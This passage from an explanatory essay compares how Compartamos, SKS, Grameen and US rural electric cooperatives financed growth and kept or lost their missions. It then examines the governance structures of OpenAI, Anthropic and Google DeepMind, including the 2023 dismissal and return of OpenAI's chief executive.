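Shareholders with a public purpose held two-thirds of the company until the sale, enough to insist on lower rates if they had voted together. They did not, probably in part because the profits also served them. ACCION could use $135 million from Mexico to help lenders elsewhere, so it had invested to shape a lender but ended up owning it partly for income, a distinction that Eldar and Ørberg draw. CGAP also blamed itself because its grant had set no conditions on future interest rates or profits. It had trusted the founders' motives and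 expected competition to keep both down.

Later evidence suggests that lower rates might have benefited both borrowers and Compartamos. In an experiment reported in Karlan and Zinman's *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (2019), Compartamos charged randomly chosen rates in 80 regions for 29 months. In the first year, a rate 10 percent lower (90 instead of 100, say) led people to borrow about 11 percent more. By the third year they borrowed about 29 percent more, so interest income would be roughly 16 percent higher. Karlan and Zinman found that Compartamos's profit rose from the second year, though the estimate is imprecise, and that competitors did not cut their own rates. The experiment can't show whether lower rates would have benefited both in 2000, when Compartamos had much less capital to lend.

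### Grameen's deposits and borrower-owners

Grameen Bank funds its loans largely from savings deposits, and its borrowers own most of it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, put the borrowers' legal claim at 97 percent of the bank's net worth in the years after the Compartamos sale. If a lender like this overcharges each customer by $10, nearly all of the profit belongs to the customers as a group. Outside shareholders gain nothing, so the lender has no reason to raise its rate to please them.

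But Grameen's members had contributed only about $7.5 million in capital, or $1.40 each. Grameen also had substantial help from Japan and Western donors, which later lenders could not count on. The Center for Global Development concluded that Grameen had not shown that microfinance could grow large through cooperative ownership alone. Taking deposits also requires a regulator's permission. Compartamos received its banking license in 2006, after most of the growth that made its shares valuable, and SKS took no deposits.

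### SKS and the collapse of repayment

Vikram Akula founded SKS as a nonprofit in 1998 and turned it into a company in 2004, according to MicroCapital. SKS gave its borrowers a stake through five trusts that held shares for borrowing groups. CGAP's *Has the Microfinance Market Come of Age?* called this approach promising but reported concerns that the trusts had given Akula and one other person too much of their decision-making power.

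SKS earned much less on its capital than Compartamos did. Baide, writing for MicroCapital, put its return on equity at about 22 percent in March 2010. Without new shareholders, and with a constant ratio of debt to equity, SKS could have increased its lending by about 22 percent a year. CGAP's *Indian Microfinance Goes Public* reports that its loans had grown by 165 percent a year since 2004, enough to multiply a loan book about 130-fold in five years. Investors paid for most of this growth, including $127 million in four rounds over three years. Compartamos had funded much of its growth from what its borrowers paid, whereas SKS relied on shareholders, who expected further growth in return.

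On 28 July 2010 SKS sold shares to the public. Existing shareholders sold some of their shares, as in the Compartamos sale, but SKS also issued new ones, which gave it more money to lend. The sale valued the company at $1.5 billion, which Chen, Rasmussen and colleagues put at 40 times its yearly earnings. At that price, yearly profit was only 2.5 percent of what buyers paid, so they were counting on SKS to keep expanding quickly.

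Yunus said the sale was "endangering the whole mission". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Microfinance Group Goes Public for Good or Ill* contrasted this with the writer Matthew Bishop's argument that Compartamos had almost certainly grown faster as a company than it could have as a nonprofit. That argument was less reassuring for SKS, because fast growth was becoming dangerous. Indian microlenders had grown from 10.5 million clients to 26.7 million in four years. MFTransparency's *What Do IPOs Bring to Microfinance* warned that more and more clients had several loans at once. A woman with three lenders can repay each one with money from the others, so her repayment record looks perfect until one of them stops lending.

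In October 2010, less than three months after the sale, the government of Andhra Pradesh, SKS's home state, issued an emergency order restricting how microlenders could lend and collect. Press reports had linked suicides among borrowers to heavy debts and harsh collection. Most borrowers in the state then stopped repaying their loans.

The collapse was so quick because microloans have no collateral. Borrowers repay mainly to keep their access to the next loan, as CGAP had noted of Compartamos, and that reason disappears once they no longer expect one. The group guarantee then gives them a reason to stop, because a woman who keeps paying after most of her group has stopped risks having to cover the others' debts.

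By March 2013, SKS was reporting a return on equity of minus 73 percent, according to Blanco at MicroCapital. The share sale probably helped it survive. The valuation at the sale implies that SKS then had about $360 million of its own capital, some of it new, and shareholders cannot demand their money back when a lender makes losses. The sale came too late to have caused the overlending, and unlisted lenders in the state suffered the same collapse. But private investors had already been funding rapid growth for several years, and the prospect of a listing may have encouraged it. SKS changed its name to Bharat Financial Inclusion in 2016 and merged in 2019 into IndusInd Bank, which can lend from deposits.

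### Loan size as a sign of drift

Poorer people usually borrow less, so researchers often treat a rising average loan as a sign that a lender has moved to better-off customers. Compartamos's average loan grew from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006. CGAP doubted that this growth proved such a move, because when Compartamos offered a choice of first loans, almost every customer took the largest. CGAP thought branches moving into richer neighborhoods would be better evidence.

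An average can also rise without any poor customer losing out. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers with $100 each and adds 50 borrowers with $400 each. Its average loan doubles to $200, but it still serves the original 100. Average loan size also doesn't reflect the price of the loans. In 2005 the typical microlender's average loan was 43.5 percent of national income per person, and Compartamos's was 5.4 percent. By this measure Compartamos was among the lenders most focused on the poor, although it charged them more than almost any other lender did.

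Loan sizes show little mission drift across the industry as a whole. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The median loan was $332, adjusted for local prices. Loans did not grow as lenders aged, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Lenders also did not shift towards cities or away from group loans, though they favoured women slightly less.

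Mersland and Strøm found that lenders with more profit per client made larger loans, but that high costs per client had a stronger effect, about 0.85 against 0.54 on a common scale. A lender that wants more profit can therefore move to richer customers or cut its costs, and in this period cost-cutting seems to have offset the effect of profit on loan size. They also cite an earlier study of 124 lenders in 49 countries by Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, who found that lenders could pursue financial goals aggressively and stay true to their mission.

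Neither result is much evidence about lenders that sell shares. Most microlenders in the period had not sold any. The lenders in Mersland and Strøm's sample had all sought ratings, mainly to attract outside funding, so the sample probably leaves out the weakest ones. Mersland and Strøm called for rigorous studies of nonprofits that had become companies.

### What the loans did for borrowers

The argument for commercial growth assumes that each loan does a borrower some good. Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015) tested this in *Microcredit Impacts*, working with Compartamos as it entered part of the northern state of Sonora in 2009. They divided the area into 238 neighborhoods and towns and chose at random which would get loans and door-to-door promotion. The loans cost about 110 percent a year. An average of 27 months after lending began, an independent firm surveyed 16,560 likely borrowers.

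In the places with loans, borrowers' businesses had higher revenue and spending, but their profits and household income did not detectably change. Women gained slightly more say in household decisions. The researchers found little sign that the loans hurt the people who were worst off, which counts against the harshest criticism of high interest rates.

The trial was better at ruling out large effects than small ones. Only 19 percent of the people surveyed in the places with loans had borrowed from Compartamos, compared with 6 percent in the other places. If a loan raised a borrower's income by $40 a month, average income in the two groups would differ by only about $5, which is hard to detect given the ordinary differences between households. Angelucci and colleagues concluded that the loans were probably not transformative for the average borrower, for better or worse. Compartamos helped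 fund the study, but the researchers kept control of the analysis.

These results weaken the case for charging high interest rates to grow faster. If the typical borrower gains a little, reaching ten times as many people is still worthwhile, but charging existing borrowers an extra $80 a year to get there sooner is harder to justify. The trial cannot show whether the same loans would have helped more at a lower rate, because Compartamos offered everyone in it the same product.

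Compartamos reached its founders' goal of a million borrowers. MicroCapital reported 1.2 million borrowers for 2008 and a return on equity of 55 percent, about the same as before the share sale, so the competition that CGAP had counted on was not yet reducing profits. By 2012 Compartamos had 2.3 million borrowers. The bank now belongs to a listed company, Gentera, according to Alpha Spread's *Gentera SAB de CV*, and Gentera paid its shareholders a dividend in April 2026, according to Marketlog's *Gentera SAB de CV*. Banco Compartamos' *Programa de Certificados Bursátiles Bancarios de Largo Plazo con Carácter Revolvente* (2025) describes a plan to sell up to 25 billion pesos of bonds, roughly $1.3 billion. That is nearly 20 times what the company had raised from bonds by the time of the share sale, and it can raise this money without giving up any more votes.

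## Rural electric cooperatives: growth on public loans without shareholders

American farmers who wanted electricity in the 1930s borrowed almost the whole cost of their power lines from the federal government. Unlike Compartamos's borrowers, who supplied much of its capital but owned none of its shares, the farmers together owned the cooperatives that ran the lines.

In 1935 only 10.9 percent of American farms had electricity, although the first central power station had opened in 1882. Farms were expensive to reach because they were far apart. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes a 1925 trade magazine that counted 50 to 200 customers per mile of line in cities and an average of three in the country. Private companies usually asked farmers for $2,000 to $3,000 a mile to build a line, then charged them more for electricity than townspeople.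 These figures come from *Rural Lines—USA* (1981), a history by the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that lent the farmers money.

A committee of private utilities told the agency that very few farms needing electricity for major work lacked it, when 89 percent of farms had no electricity. The companies asked for public loans, but their plan would have cost more than the $100 million available and still fallen short of widespread coverage, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

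### A lender with conditions

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 as part of a jobs program. Its first head, the engineer Morris Cooke, insisted that it make loans instead of grants. A year later Congress told it to give preference to public bodies and nonprofits. The loans ran for 25 years at the rate the government paid on its own long-term debt, close to 3 percent. In 1944 Congress fixed the rate at 2 percent, extended the maximum term to 35 years and removed the program's expiry date.

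About 90 percent of the early money went to cooperatives. A customer paid $5 to join and got one vote for the board, however much electricity she used. A cooperative credits any surplus to its members in proportion to their bills. If it collects $1 million in a year and spends $950,000, a member who paid $500 receives a credit of $25. The cooperative keeps that credit as working capital for some years before paying it out. The customers therefore hold both the control rights and the cash-flow rights.

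The REA kept some control too. It wanted about three members for each mile of line and evidence that the project could repay its loan. It approved managers and accountants and checked contracts for buying electricity. Under the *Rural Electrification Act of 1936* (USDA edition), a borrower also may not sell property it bought with the loans until it has repaid them, unless the government consents. A co-op's directors therefore could not easily have arranged a conversion like that of Blue Cross of California.

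Members also contributed labor and access to their land. Local organizers usually took no pay, and many customers read their own meters. By 1941 landowners had signed more than a million agreements to let lines cross their property, and the REA did not let co-ops use its loans to pay members for this access.

Private companies sometimes responded to a new co-op by quickly building "spite lines" through the best part of the area it planned to serve. A co-op left with only the remote farms could not cover its costs, so the lines hurt co-ops much as commercial insurers hurt the Blue Cross plans by taking their healthy customers. Many states later ended the tactic by giving each electricity supplier an exclusive territory.

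### How much the cheap loan paid for

*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2013) describes a typical early project as a $230,000 loan for 250 miles of line serving about 800 customers. Commercial lenders charged around 6 percent for such loans. The table shows the project's annual payment on different terms, assuming equal payments until the loan is repaid.

| Terms | Yearly payment | Per customer |
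|---|---|---|
| Commercial: 6 percent over 25 years | $18,000 | $22.50 |
| REA in the late 1930s: 3 percent over 25 years | $13,200 | $16.50 |
| REA from 1944: 2 percent over 35 years | $9,200 | $11.50 |

The 1944 loan terms cut the yearly cost of the line by about half. Of the $11 each customer saved, roughly $8 came from the lower interest rate and $3 from the extra ten years to repay.

The saving was large compared with the rest of the bill. In December 1939 the average customer on REA-financed lines used 50 kilowatt-hours a month. At the wholesale price the REA sought, about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that power cost $6 a year. Line and power together would have cost $28.50 with the commercial loan and $17.50 with the 1944 loan, not counting staff and repairs.

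Cheaper construction helped about as much as cheaper loans. Kitchens and Fishback report that REA designs cut the cost of a line from $2,000 a mile to $850. Stronger wire let crews set about 18 poles a mile instead of 30, and teams of specialists moved along the road like an assembly line. At $2,000 a mile, the same project would have cost $500,000, and even on the 1944 terms each customer would have owed $25 a year, more than under the commercial loan at $850 a mile.

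Kitchens and Fishback valued the early interest subsidy at 18.9 percent of the loan, compared with borrowing at the 5 percent rate on farm mortgages. The cost to taxpayers was smaller, because until 1944 the REA charged roughly what the government paid to borrow. Borrowers repaid most of the money. At the end of 1942 only 0.7 percent of them were behind on principal, and more than half were ahead of schedule. By September 1980 the agency had lent or guaranteed $35.5 billion and written off $44,478, or about one dollar in 800,000. But it had made most of the guarantees in the previous few years, for large power stations, and nobody yet knew whether the borrowers would repay those loans.

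### What electricity did for farms

The share of farms with electricity rose from about 10 percent in 1935 to over 30 percent in 1940 and over 78 percent in 1949. Kitchens and Fishback studied 1,377 counties that each had fewer than 20,000 people in 1930. They tested whether counties that received more REA money per farm between 1935 and 1939 did better over the decade, controlling for other New Deal spending and for conditions before the program.

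The value of output per farm fell by about 5 percent during the 1930s in counties that received loans. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that without the average loan it would have fallen by about 10 percent. The loans also account for about an eighth of the fall in infant deaths in those counties. They had little effect on manufacturing or retail earnings and no clear effect on population.

The REA chose where to lend, so the counties that got loans may already have been improving faster than others. Kitchens and Fishback controlled for each county's distance from the existing grid, the REA's main criterion, but distance explains only about 3 percent of the variation in lending. Counties with energetic organizers, for example, may have received more loans and also had better farmers. Kitchens and Fishback also tested whether the later loans were correlated with changes in the 1920s, before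 the REA existed. They found no correlation, which makes it less likely that earlier differences between counties explain the results, though they had the data to run the test for only some outcomes.

Lewis and Severnini estimated the value of rural electricity by tracking land prices, house prices and incomes as more than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Farms near a new plant tended to get electricity sooner, but companies built the plants mainly for cities, and rural customers used less than 10 percent of the output. Whether a farming county got a plant nearby was therefore nearly random. People will pay more to live where life is easier or land is more productive, so land and house prices show what electricity was worth to them.

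Access to electricity was worth 24 percent of the average rural household's yearly income, according to one study. The benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even where there were fewer than four farms to the mile. By 2000, counties that had gained access early had 15 percent more people than similar counties that had gained it late. The study covers electricity from any supplier, so it is evidence about the value of the mission of rural electrification, not about cooperatives in particular.

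Private companies had probably underestimated how much farmers valued electricity. In an experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, in the 1920s, farms used 50 percent more electricity than the organizers had predicted. Farmers still needed long-term credit for the line and for the wiring and appliances that made it useful. The co-ops' early repayments suggest that much of the countryside was a sound investment on those terms, although free labor and low interest helped.

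### Borrowing for power stations

The first co-ops mostly bought electricity wholesale and delivered it to their members. As members used more, groups of local co-ops set up generation and transmission cooperatives, or power co-ops, to make their own. Representatives of the local co-ops sit on a power co-op's board.

Power stations cost far more than lines. In the late 1960s the co-ops needed about $480 million of capital a year, while Congress provided about $330 million. In 1969 they founded their own lender, the National Rural Utilities Cooperative Finance Corporation, which raised money from their members and borrowed on the private market. In December 1972 the Department of Agriculture announced in a press release, with little warning, that new loans would carry 5 percent interest. More than 3,000 people wrote in, most of them to complain. The following May Congress accepted 5 percent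 as the standard rate but let the REA guarantee loans from other lenders, so that the co-ops could finance large plants.

The guarantees allowed co-ops to borrow far more. *Rural Utilities Service* (Calbom 1998), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that the agency approved about $29 billion of loans and guarantees between 1979 and 1983. Much of it went into coal and nuclear plants meant to meet growth in demand that never came. One power co-op held a minority share in a nuclear plant that was projected in 1976 to cost $430 million and had cost $3.9 billion by the time it opened in 1987.

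Cajun Electric, a power co-op in Louisiana, built a coal plant and bought a share of a nuclear one. Cost overruns and fewer customers than expected left it with too much debt for the electricity it could sell. It asked the state's regulator to raise its rates, but the regulator lowered them. In December 1994 it filed for bankruptcy, and two years later it still owed about $4.2 billion. GAO's *Financial Management* (2000) reported that the government was writing off $3 billion of this debt, on top of $1.8 billion it had already written off for other power co-ops since 1992.

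Colorado-Ute, which supplied power to co-ops in Colorado, failed earlier. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the state's regulator had called its managers and directors incompetent. The bankruptcy trustee dismissed two senior officers and told the board that he no longer needed it. He expected a loss of $38 million for 1990, despite rate increases of 8 and 12 percent.

Calbom pointed to a weakness in the nonprofit form itself. A co-op that sells at cost keeps little cash, so when income falls it must quickly raise prices or cut costs. Shareholders in an ordinary company would have lost their money before the lenders did, but Cajun Electric had no shareholders, and taxpayers bore much of the loss.

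In 1996 the government classed 13 of 55 power co-ops as financially stressed, but those 13 owed nearly half of the $22.5 billion in outstanding debt. GAO's *Rural Utilities Service* (1999) found that the number of stressed co-ops had fallen to eight by 1998.

### Long contracts and coal

To protect its loans, the government requires the local co-ops that belong to a power co-op to sign contracts with it that last at least as long as the debt. With rare exceptions, the contracts oblige local co-ops to buy all their electricity from the power co-op, even if cheaper power becomes available elsewhere. The contracts make the power co-op's income predictable enough to borrow against, but they also tie members to whatever plants it has chosen.

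Tri-State, which supplies co-ops in several western states, shows how debt can make it expensive for members to leave. In 1992 it bought Colorado-Ute's coal-fired Craig Station. When two members, La Plata Electric and United Power, wanted to leave years later, Tri-State told Colorado's regulator that a fair price for leaving was more than $420 million for La Plata and more than $1.5 billion for United Power. A large exit fee can be justified, because the remaining members would otherwise have to pay the leavers' share of the debt. IEEFA, a research institute that campaigns against coal, argued that Tri-State's coal debt was part of the reason it planned to raise wholesale prices by 55 percent in the 20 years from 2030.

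Members can vote out directors who make bad investments, but few vote in most local board elections, perhaps because each of them, like Hart and Zingales's shareholder, is unlikely to decide the outcome. Customers have even less direct control over a power co-op's board, which consists of people from the local boards. Ron Lehr, a former head of Colorado's regulator, doubted that such boards regulate themselves well. In RealVail's *Former head of Colorado PUC says state's second-largest utility may be making*, he recalled Colorado-Ute's "huge, colossal blunder." Tri-State's spokesman answered that Tri-State and its members had a long and successful history of self-government.

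The members eventually changed direction. S&P Global reported that in 2020 a large majority supported a plan to add more than 1,000 megawatts of wind and solar power and close Craig by the end of 2029. They were also under pressure from clean-energy mandates in Colorado and New Mexico, which together accounted for 83 percent of Tri-State's sales.

The members had voted to close Craig, but at the end of 2025 the Department of Energy delayed part of that plan with an emergency order to keep one of the plant's three units available. Tri-State (2026) asked for a rehearing in January 2026, objecting that its members and those of a co-owner would bear the full cost.

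### Ninety years on

Most of the system has lasted. According to the *Electric Cooperative Fact Sheet* (2026) from NRECA, the co-ops' trade association, 830 local co-ops and 60 power co-ops serve 42 million people in 48 states and reach 92 percent of the counties with persistent poverty. They return more than $1.3 billion a year to their members, or about $56 for each of the 23 million homes, farms and businesses they supply. Their territory covers 56 percent of the country's land, according to the California Lighting Technology Center's page *National Rural Electric Cooperative Association*. The REA counted 981 cooperatives among its borrowers in 1980, so the total has fallen only slightly, and mergers may explain part of the fall.

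The mission has loosened, though. In 1936 "rural" meant outside any town of more than 1,500 people. Since 2008 the limit has been 20,000, and areas already served by a borrower with an outstanding loan kept their eligibility. Some co-ops now supply fast-growing suburbs, which need a special lender much less than a farm at the end of a three-mile line does. Lewis and Severnini found that early electrification probably encouraged suburbs to spread, so this change is partly a result of success.

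Public lending continues, though the last authority to make 2 percent loans ended in 1996. At an anniversary event in May 2026, officials said some co-ops had borrowed since the 1930s and new ones were still joining, according to NRECA's *REA at 90 Years*. The lender's priorities change with elections. In 2022 Congress set aside $9.7 billion to help rural co-ops move to cleaner power, and in March 2025 the Department of Agriculture invited recipients to revise their plans to suit the new administration's energy policy. NRECA's *2025 Year In Review* records that the co-ops supported repealing the 2024 federal rules on power plant pollution, which they considered a threat to reliable and affordable supply.

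The co-ops are now planning another wave of construction, partly for data centers, including those that run AI models. Power co-ops expect to spend $88 billion over ten years, more than double their forecast of three years earlier. Nearly $29 billion of that spending would go to gas plants. By July 2026 they had announced more than 18 gigawatts of new capacity, including 13 gigawatts of gas.

The failures of the 1980s are a warning. One power co-op described by Calbom overbuilt because it expected growth linked to two aluminum companies. When the price of aluminum fell, the companies threatened to leave unless they got cheaper electricity. The state's regulator, afraid of losing them, refused to let rates rise, and the co-op went bankrupt in 1996, owing the government $1.1 billion.

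A data center could expose a co-op in the same way. Suppose a co-op with 20,000 homes borrows $1 billion at 5 percent over 30 years to build a plant for one data center. It owes about $65 million a year. If the data center closes and nobody else buys the power, each household's share is about $3,250 a year. The co-op can avoid this by making the data center guarantee the debt before construction starts. NRECA lists large loads first among its 2026 priorities and includes protecting existing members under that heading.

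### Why the lines did better than the power stations

Whether the co-ops repaid their loans depended on what the loans financed. Local co-ops repaid nearly all of their loans for lines, while power co-ops did not repay many of their loans for power stations. Both had the same lender, the same members and no outside investors, so the absence of shareholders can't explain either result.

Power line technology changed slowly. A design that survived an Iowa ice storm in 1938 remained useful for decades, so a co-op could spread the cost over 35 years with little risk that something better would replace it. A nuclear plant might take ten years to build, during which safety rules, interest rates and demand could all change. Households were also steadier customers than an aluminum smelter, which could move away. Once a family had wired its house, it kept using electricity, and the three families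 on each mile of line could not all leave at once.

Protected territory made power lines a safer investment because a co-op that had paid to reach distant farms did not have to compete for the closer ones. It did less to protect investment in power stations. Calbom compared 33 power co-ops that were not in financial distress with their regional competitors and found that 27 had higher costs than the investor-owned utilities. Long contracts with their members shielded the power co-ops for a while, but some members went to court to get out of them.

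The public lender's patience helped in both cases, but it also had a drawback. The government could wait 35 years for a farm line to pay because it didn't need to sell its stake or report a quarterly profit. By 1998 it had never foreclosed on a loan, and it forgave large debts instead of closing the plants. Members kept their electricity, but a power co-op could borrow billions from a lender that didn't expect to lose its own money if the forecasts were wrong.

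## How AI labs compare with these organizations

No AI lab has a lender as patient as the one that financed farmers' power lines. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by selling shares, and both have set up unusual governance structures to stop shareholders from deciding what they do. Google DeepMind, the third large American-owned lab, is owned and funded by Alphabet.

### Who controls the labs

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and investors exchanged their capped claims on profit for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 percent of the equity, plus a special share that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26 percent and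 still control the board.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and attached conditions. The most important one, described in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether to release it after an internal group has assessed the risks. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but most of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's.

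Elon Musk's lawsuit could have undone this arrangement. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, asked the court to make it pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and reverse the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The judge accepted the jury's finding that he had sued too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported in May that he planned to appeal. California may be the more serious threat, because a state attorney general can enforce a charity's duties without having donated to it. Bracy, whose coalition of over 50 organizations campaigns on OpenAI, reported in July that the attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation.

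Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Under its prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders share control. The trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public investors have the remaining 49.9 percent, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Fortune traced the design to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times.

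The founders own only about 10 percent of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They would keep control even if they sold or gave away those shares, because their special share counts for 50.1 percent however many other shares exist. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the special share for nothing and the trust keeps its seats, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

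Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained power as investors put in more money, whereas founders usually lose it. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise with time or fundraising, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can replace a majority of the directors, who can, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, where normally only independent directors may sit. She is the chief executive's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

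Google holds all the control and cash-flow rights in DeepMind, as AT&T did in Bell Labs. Google can change DeepMind's mission without the approval of a trust, a foundation or an attorney general, and DeepMind does not have to persuade outside investors to keep funding its research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four; the founders' votes decide the other three | Google controls the lab |
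| Mission body's claim on profits | About 26 percent | None | No mission body |
| Main sources of money | Investors and customers | Investors and customers | Google's profits |
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive, or the Foundation's committee | Not clear from the prospectus | Google |

### The quarrel over precedents

The campaigners who compared OpenAI to the health conversions of the 1990s want a foundation independent of the company to hold the full value of what the charity built, for the public's benefit. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would choose the new company's directors, and that the company could not change its mission or sell itself without the nonprofit's consent. When the nonprofit moved assets into the for-profit arm in 2019, it received a stake that an independent valuer had judged to be worth as much as those assets.

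Blue Cross of California made a similar argument in 1993, when it had sold part of WellPoint but kept 98 percent of the votes, and it eventually had to give everything to charity. That history weakens OpenAI's claim that continued control settles the matter. But the California remedy gave the new charities money and almost no say over the insurer. The same remedy at OpenAI would have produced a very rich foundation that could not stop the release of a dangerous model. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She also doubted that directors who sit on both boards could disregard financial gain: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

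The Foundation could have both control and independence if it appointed company directors who did not sit on its own board, as some Danish foundations do. The campaigners have the stronger argument on this point. OpenAI has moved slightly towards this separation. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's. Two months earlier, OpenAI gave the heads of two banks full seats on the company's board, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

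The Foundation has been much slower than the California charities to turn its wealth into grants. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 0.02 percent. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, or about 0.6 percent of the same total. Novo Nordisk's foundation pays out about 1.4 percent, even though it would lose control of the company if it sold many shares. OpenAI's Foundation doesn't have that constraint, though it would find a large block of shares easier to sell once the company lists.

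OpenAI's formal structure looks more like Novo's than Blue Cross's. Novo's foundation owns 28 percent of the company and OpenAI's owns 26, and each can choose its company's board. But Eldar and Ørberg think Denmark's success with foundation ownership doesn't transfer well, because most Danish foundations own companies for income, while OpenAI's nonprofit owns one to steer it.

In its letter, OpenAI denied that Microsoft controls it. It pointed out that Microsoft's observer on the nonprofit's board, a role that ended in July 2024 after less than a year, had no vote and took no part in discussions that could create a conflict. OpenAI also listed changes it had made since 2023, such as a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. These answer a charge about formal control, but Eldar and Ørberg's point concerns what investors can do without it.

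Anthropic's trust resembles a Danish foundation even less, because it has no claim on profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises two further doubts. Research on Danish foundations suggests that they do best when their directors feel like owners, but Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and two of the first five had left and not been replaced by the time the chapter appeared. The trust also lacks an outside enforcer. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, and its lawyers say that only the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders may sue over it. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue because trustees let through an unsafe product that is profitable.

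Mozilla is the precedent with the fewest conflicts of this kind, since its foundation owns the whole company. A lab could not easily copy this structure, because it has to pay for each new model before it can sell it. Firefox earned more from search than it cost to run within a few years of its release, so Mozilla could fund its growth from income.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, make a less flattering comparison, to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026) summarizes their paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company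 that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by at least $20 billion within months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell there, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made the same mistake in 2023, harming both investors and their own cause. He prefers Anthropic's design because, before the share sale, a large enough majority of its investors could abolish the trust. He expects trustees who know this to push in their preferred direction but back off if investors strongly object. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now needs substantial agreement from several parties. A trust that backs off whenever investors strongly object would avoid a repeat of OpenAI's November 2023 crisis, but it would also give way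 in the situation Anthropic created it for.

By Fried and Reiter's count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have installed mission guardians who can override investors. The count leaves out Denmark, where Novo's foundation has refused mergers and replaced a chairman without a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Novo's foundation loses money when the company does, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's lost nothing when Unilever's shares fell. Ben & Jerry's is therefore a fair warning about guardians with no financial stake in the business, a description that fits Anthropic's trustees better than OpenAI's Foundation.

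### Employees and suppliers who hold equity

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No shareholder could vote the board out, and it had no duty to make money for anyone, yet Altman returned within five days.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes Altman's return to OpenAI to two "superstakeholders," the company's engineers and Microsoft. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can only sell their shares or vote against the directors, but the engineers and Microsoft could stop the company from working. Altman had told an interviewer that the lab's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

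A hypothetical engineer illustrates the incentives of OpenAI's employees. Her stake was worth $1 million when investors valued the company at $29 billion. In November 2023 she was waiting to sell it at a valuation of more than $80 billion, for about $2.8 million. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the investors who were going to buy employees' equity began to pull out, and some considered valuing the company at zero. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. She therefore risked little by threatening to leave, and if the threat worked, she could still sell her stake for about $2.8 million.

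Nearly all of the 770 or so employees made that threat. Whether they acted from loyalty or for money, the outcome depended on people the nonprofit structure had not accounted for. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the pressure to Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff, so ordinary investors also played a part.

There is disagreement about whether the mission was at stake. An outside review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, led to Altman's dismissal. Fried takes a different view based on what followed. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe lab, but he is still there, while the directors who cared most about safety and several leading researchers have left. The directors lost most of their power to act on their reasons for dismissing him, whatever those were.

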